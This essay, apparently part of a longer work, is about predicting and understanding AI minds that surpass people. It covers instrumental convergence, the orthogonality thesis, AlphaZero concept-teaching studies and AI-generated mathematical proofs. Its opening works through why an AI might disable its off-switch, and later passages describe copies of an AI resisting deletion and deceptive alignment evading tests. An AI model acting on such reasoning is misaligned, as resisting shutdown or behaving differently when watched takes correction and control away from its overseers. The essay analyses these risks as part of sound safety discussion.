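Suppose that an AI has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Disabling the switch would take some time and reduce the 90% to 85%, but nobody could then turn the AI off, so its overall chance would rise from 63% to 85%. An AI that cared only about the task would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death.

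If people had a 40% chance of catching the AI in the attempt and stopping it for good, its chance of success would fall to 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. Under the thesis, then, an AI has a reason to resist being switched off, but whether it does so depends on its other options and what it could lose by resisting.

Critics have also questioned individual items on the list. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control the goals of the improved version. They also cite J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds the case for some subgoals plausible and for others weak. But Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and developers don't choose them that way. For instance, an AI whose goal is to do nothing has little use for resources, but few companies would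 pay for one.

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, concludes that convergence makes superintelligent machines "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint". That seems about right, since someone who knows that a company wants to make money can predict that it will try to stay solvent, but not what it will sell.

In a talk on the same subject, Omohundro (2009) made the bolder claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on a particular architecture as it learns and improves itself. If he is right, the most capable minds could be much more alike than the range of possible minds suggests, and knowing how one worked would help people predict the others. But systems can have similar subgoals without having similar architectures, just as birds and aircraft both need fuel but use it in very different ways.

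### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, people could not predict that a superintelligence would have better goals just because it was more intelligent. Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A route planner works equally well whether the driver is going to a hospital or to a bank robbery, and Bostrom thinks planning in general is neutral in the same way.

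A mind could still change its goals after thinking about them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why this might be rare. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the AI keeps its old goal.

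Häggström also describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will destroy it and any paperclips the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will make and preserve 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal. So even the prediction that a superior mind will keep its goals can fail when that mind has to deal with others.

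The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often misuse it to conclude that hostile AI is likely. Most combinations of letters are possible too, but knowing that does little to help us predict what the next book will contain. To predict a machine's goals, we need to know how its makers trained it and what they rewarded.

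### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

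They think both premises are true if read the right way, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence. The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control, which draws on Good's argument for an explosion, is about general intelligence, meaning human-like ability in all areas, but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent mind can also think about its ends, as people do when they give up an ambition because it would hurt someone.

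Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo to show why one meaning of "intelligence" won't do for both premises. In the standard story, the program realizes that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realizes that some things are more important than winning at Go. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. But if the improved version can think about electricity, governments and human intentions, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether winning is worth the harm.

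Häggström replies that the program could ask this and still carry on. A mind can consider an idea without accepting it, and intelligent minds are also better at rejecting false ideas. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that sparing humanity is no better than killing everyone, other things being equal. It can also understand that killing people ends their happiness, but it has no reason to care. On this view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because an instrumentally intelligent mind can also think about ethics.

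Häggström's reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and any mind that knows them must act on them. All three claims are controversial. Häggström doubts that they are all true but thinks nobody can rule it out. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

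Bales and colleagues reply more simply that many people with general intelligence have threatened huge numbers of others without examining their goals in the way Müller and Cannon describe. This is good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but weaker evidence about minds that might reflect much more than these people did.

The outcome of this argument matters less for prediction than it first appears. Even if superior minds do revise their goals through reflection, people would still have to know which goals they would reach, and Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though it might not involve harming anyone. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, asks how many different final goals such minds could arrive at. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could arrive at almost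 any goal, while a compelling objective morality would leave only one possibility. Nobody knows how many there are, but if there were only a few, people might be able to predict a superior mind's eventual goals without understanding the reasoning that led to them.

### Without stable goals or a single self

All these predictions assume the mind has goals. Eric Drexler has argued that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of its own. Joe Carlsmith expects goals to appear anyway, because they are so useful in complicated tasks that developers will build them in or training will produce them. If the idea of a goal didn't apply to a superior mind at all, we couldn't use the argument for convergence to predict its behavior.

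A changing goal is less of a problem, because the goal only has to last as long as the events being predicted. A chess player who takes up gardening next year will still try to win this afternoon. Similarly, an AI that receives a new task every hour may be predictable within each hour, but nobody could combine those predictions to forecast what it will do over a year.

In the 1998 debate, Vinge doubted that minds made of shifting processes on many computers would have a persistent identity, so it might be unclear whose behaviour people were trying to predict. But the argument that an AI would try to survive doesn't require attachment to a self, since the robot would stay running only to fetch the coffee. If a thousand copies of an AI shared one goal, each could accept its own deletion because the other 999 would keep pursuing that goal. Together, though, they might strongly resist an attempt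 to delete them all or to change the goal. An experiment that threatened only one copy would not detect this resistance.

Some predictions would hold even for minds without goals or selves, because they depend on selection. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 programs copy themselves and double in number every month, while the other 990 do nothing. After seven months there are 1,280 copying programs, a majority, even if none of them wants to spread. An observer could predict that programs good at spreading would become common without knowing what they think, just as biologists predict that bacteria will become resistant to a widely used antibiotic.

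### What follows for risk

How well we understand a mind doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but it was harmless because it could only play chess. A machine that people understand can still do harm. Müller and Cannon reject the argument for catastrophe from superintelligence, but they warn that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

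Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has a harmful goal. If it has one, reading its plans would reveal it four times out of five, and there are no false alarms. If she reads the plans and finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 2%, but if she can't understand them, it stays at 10%. She has then lost a check that could have reassured her or warned her in time, though the AI is no more likely to be dangerous than before.

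Surprising actions are also harder to interpret when the goal is in doubt. A chess player who sees Deep Blue make a strange move knows it probably helps Deep Blue win. If a superior AI proposes a strange change to a city's water supply, an official who can't follow its reasoning doesn't know whether the change is a brilliant idea, a mistake or an attack. The AI's greater skill makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it would help with an attack as much as with an improvement.

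People can instead judge the mind by its results, as a patient may trust a surgeon with a high success rate without understanding the operation. This works well for tasks that people can easily give the machine many times. It works less well if the machine behaves safely during tests and differently afterwards, which AI researchers call deceptive alignment. It also helps little with a decision people can make only once, such as whether to give a machine control of a country's weapons, because there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a success rate.

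## How well do people understand machines that already surpass them?

Computers have been able to beat the best chess players since the 1990s and the best Go players since 2016. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. None of these systems is a superintelligence, because each outperforms people only at some tasks. But researchers can use them to test whether people can learn from a machine that outperforms them, instead of relying on analogies with dogs and nine-year-olds.

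### Looking for new ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in the activity of its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. *PNAS* published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

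AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when it clearly preferred one line of play to another, it had a reason, and that the reason would show up in the network's activity. They looked for these reasons as follows:

1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any idea behind the stronger version's choice was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
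2. They recorded the network's activity along the line AlphaZero chose and along worse lines that its search had considered. In the layer they mainly studied, the activity for each position is a list of 16,384 numbers.
3. They looked for a set of multipliers, one for each number, that would give the chosen line a higher total than the worse lines at every step. They preferred sets in which most of the multipliers were zero. Each set represents one concept.
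4. They searched for other positions that fitted the same multipliers and used these as examples of the concept.

Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, which were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the chosen line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 for a worse one. Multiplying them by 1, 0 and 0 and adding the results gives 0.9 for the chosen line and 0.3 for the worse one, so the first number is enough to separate the two. That number might reflect something like the safety of the king, but nobody has to know that in advance, as they would to use a probe.

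Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept they looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the example positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the students were learning something specific from the concept's examples.

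The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and then from the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 concepts that entered the first filter, about 17 passed both.

### What the grandmasters learned

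Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later won the title. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions along with some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. These are the scores in the 2023 version:

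| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 puzzles, or 16 for the fourth grandmaster. Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or an easier second set could explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. In the 2023 version they wrote that the results "show" an improvement, and in the journal version they wrote that the results "suggest" one.

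The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they grasped some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This apparently wasteful detour weakens the enemy king's defence by drawing the pawn forward, which makes a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why the pawn was now a target. The same player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

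Another concept involved giving up material, such as a pawn, to gain space. Before the lesson, the grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, but not all the ideas behind it. After the lesson, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because the opponent seemed able to stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably did not learn this concept, and suggest that teaching it may require more examples.

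The researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. Their closest description of one was manoeuvres that span the whole board. They taught with examples instead, as chess coaches often do. This worked because grandmasters can see what several complicated positions have in common. A beginner who studied the same dozen puzzles would probably learn very little.

Most of the new ideas combined familiar ones in ways that go against the usual advice. People learn rules of thumb, such as moving the king to safety early, and then tend to overlook moves that break them. AlphaZero was never taught these rules, and its training rewarded a slow win as much as a quick one. Schut and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. If it is right, the grandmasters had missed these ideas out of habit, not because they were unable to think of them.

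### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and people still discuss it. Professionals began to study Go programs' games and later practised with similar programs.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

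Players can improve in this way without much understanding. A professional who memorizes a program's favourite openings will make better moves, even without knowing why they are better. A move that is new in human games may also be one the player copied from a program. The study is good evidence that people can learn from a superior player, but it doesn't show how much of that learning was imitation.

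Professionals had also missed an important weakness in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs were poor players in general, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by getting it to blunder. Once they had exposed the weakness, human experts could understand it and exploit it without a computer's help.

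### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. They cover 372 families of results, and a family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

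About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The rest depend on human reviewers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces all three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

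Independent checking has gone furthest where computers can do it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every Lean proof in the release and confirming that each was internally consistent, and adds, "not that I understood any of them". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that this establishes that the steps are valid, but not that the results are new or important.

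Reports differ on whether an advisory group of mathematicians has confirmed the results as a whole. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says it has, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

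Many mathematicians have found the papers hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt told reporters that some were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Hector Pasten looked at some of the papers and had a better impression, at least of how they cited other people's work.

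A mathematical result can be useful even when its proof is hard to understand. The release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a report from the *Financial Times*, says the result removed some technical difficulties from the work of number theorist Dongryul Kim. Kim was glad to have the problem solved, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. As of late November, nobody had finished checking it.

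### Checked and understood

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which uses basic logical axioms to check that an argument has no gaps. The kernel guarantees only the statement that the code expresses. If someone wants to prove a claim about all even numbers but accidentally defines "even" as "divisible by four", the kernel could accept a valid proof of a weaker claim.

Even when a computer has checked a proof of the right statement, the explanation written for people may not match that proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The release included a paper and a computer-checked Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks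 the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who worked through the whole paper might understand an argument that the computer had never checked.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof shows the contrast between checking and understanding most sharply, because it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and has no accompanying paper.

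Within a day, the organizations that coordinate Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. They first confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. They then checked the proof with several independent programs, some written in different programming languages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, though Alpöge says the argument also proves a more general version.

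People have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't know why it is true, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields Medalist James Maynard was "super excited" by the solution but noted that no human yet fully understands it.

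Some philosophers would not call this a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. This definition captures much of what mathematicians want, but a checked result has considerable value even without insight. Hundreds or even thousands of papers prove theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption.

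A second proof has the opposite problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians can read it, but they are still working out whether it is correct.

### How far people can catch up

In an interview recorded before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt said people may fail to understand a proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. If the proof is only badly explained, people can work out what the machine left out.

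The paper proving one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, was still 49 pages long after people had edited it for readability. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. This suggests that an unreadable machine proof can contain an idea that people can understand.

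Nobody knows whether the full Riemann proof will shrink in the same way, though Alpöge suspects that most of the text is unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, but later admitted that he was joking. Someone who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 12 years. At five pages a day, it would take 48 years, longer than most careers.

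A machine's proof is hard to understand partly because of its length and partly because readers usually get little of the knowledge surrounding it, which Terence Tao calls the "penumbra" of a proof. A mathematician who spends years on a proof learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and writes with that in mind. By contrast, OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families of results.

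Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", his term for work such as explaining results and finding better proofs. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he warns that results could arrive faster than people can review them.

AI could also help people digest proofs. The physicist Adam Brown, in another of the interviews, hoped that AI would become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. An AI teacher could greatly help someone struggling with an unfamiliar field. But the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes release shows why people would have to check its explanations. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether an English explanation describes that proof or only sounds convincing.

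### Words for a machine's concepts

If a machine has useful concepts that people lack, people may need names for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

To show how this could work, they added new words to a language model by adjusting only the numbers that represent each new word. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Length and variety are both human concepts, so the demonstration shows only that people can teach a model a word for something they already understand. It would be harder for people to learn a word for a concept that only the model has. They would probably have to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters learned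 AlphaZero's concepts and as children learn most of their first words.

A model may also be able to describe some of its own internal activity. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied the representations a language model can put into words. These are the easiest representations for people to learn about, so understanding them would not show how much the model represents but cannot describe. People can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

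### The concepts that drop out

Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that an AI student had already learned. That was sensible, because they wanted to find out whether people could learn anything new from AlphaZero. But we can't use their results to estimate what proportion of its knowledge people could learn.

Teaching experts a few concepts chosen because people can learn them does not show what share of a machine's new concepts people could learn. Suppose two machines each have 1,000 new concepts, and people could learn 900 of the first machine's but only 20 of the second's. If researchers pick a dozen learnable concepts from each machine and teach them to experts, the two studies will have equally encouraging results.

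The 97.6% of concepts removed by the first filter doesn't settle the matter either. The filter kept only concepts where the student disagreed with AlphaZero on most of the examples, so the figure is not a count of concepts that nobody could learn. The student was also a poor substitute for a human, because it was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture as the final version and may easily learn things that people can't. The search covered only concepts that a simple set of multipliers could represent, and Schut and colleagues say that it may have missed others.

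A fairer estimate would need a random sample of the concepts that AlphaZero relies on. Researchers would try to teach all of them to experts and report every failure. They could also suppress the concepts that nobody learned and measure how much worse the program played, which would show how much its strength depends on them. An expert's failure to learn a concept might still mean only that the lesson was too short or badly designed.

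The evidence from mathematics is also selective. OpenAI published the results it considered significant from about 4,000 attempts, and Infobae reports that Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems its model failed to solve. Among the published proofs, people will understand the easiest ones first. Radziwiłł's half page shows that one result had a short explanation, but it is weak evidence about the other 371 families.

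Nobody has shown that any of these machines is different in kind by Shanahan's test. AlphaZero can examine far more positions than a person, so some of its advantage comes from speed. The ideas the grandmasters learned were mostly new uses of familiar ones. The Riemann proof is extremely long, but every term in it goes back to definitions in Mathlib, which people wrote. The mathematician Ana Caraiani said the proof was in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures people created.

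These facts don't rule out a difference in kind. A machine could build a new way of thinking out of familiar definitions, just as a novelist can express a new idea in ordinary words. A concept that grandmasters failed to learn would be a good first candidate, but it wouldn't show a difference in kind if a larger human mind could have learned it.
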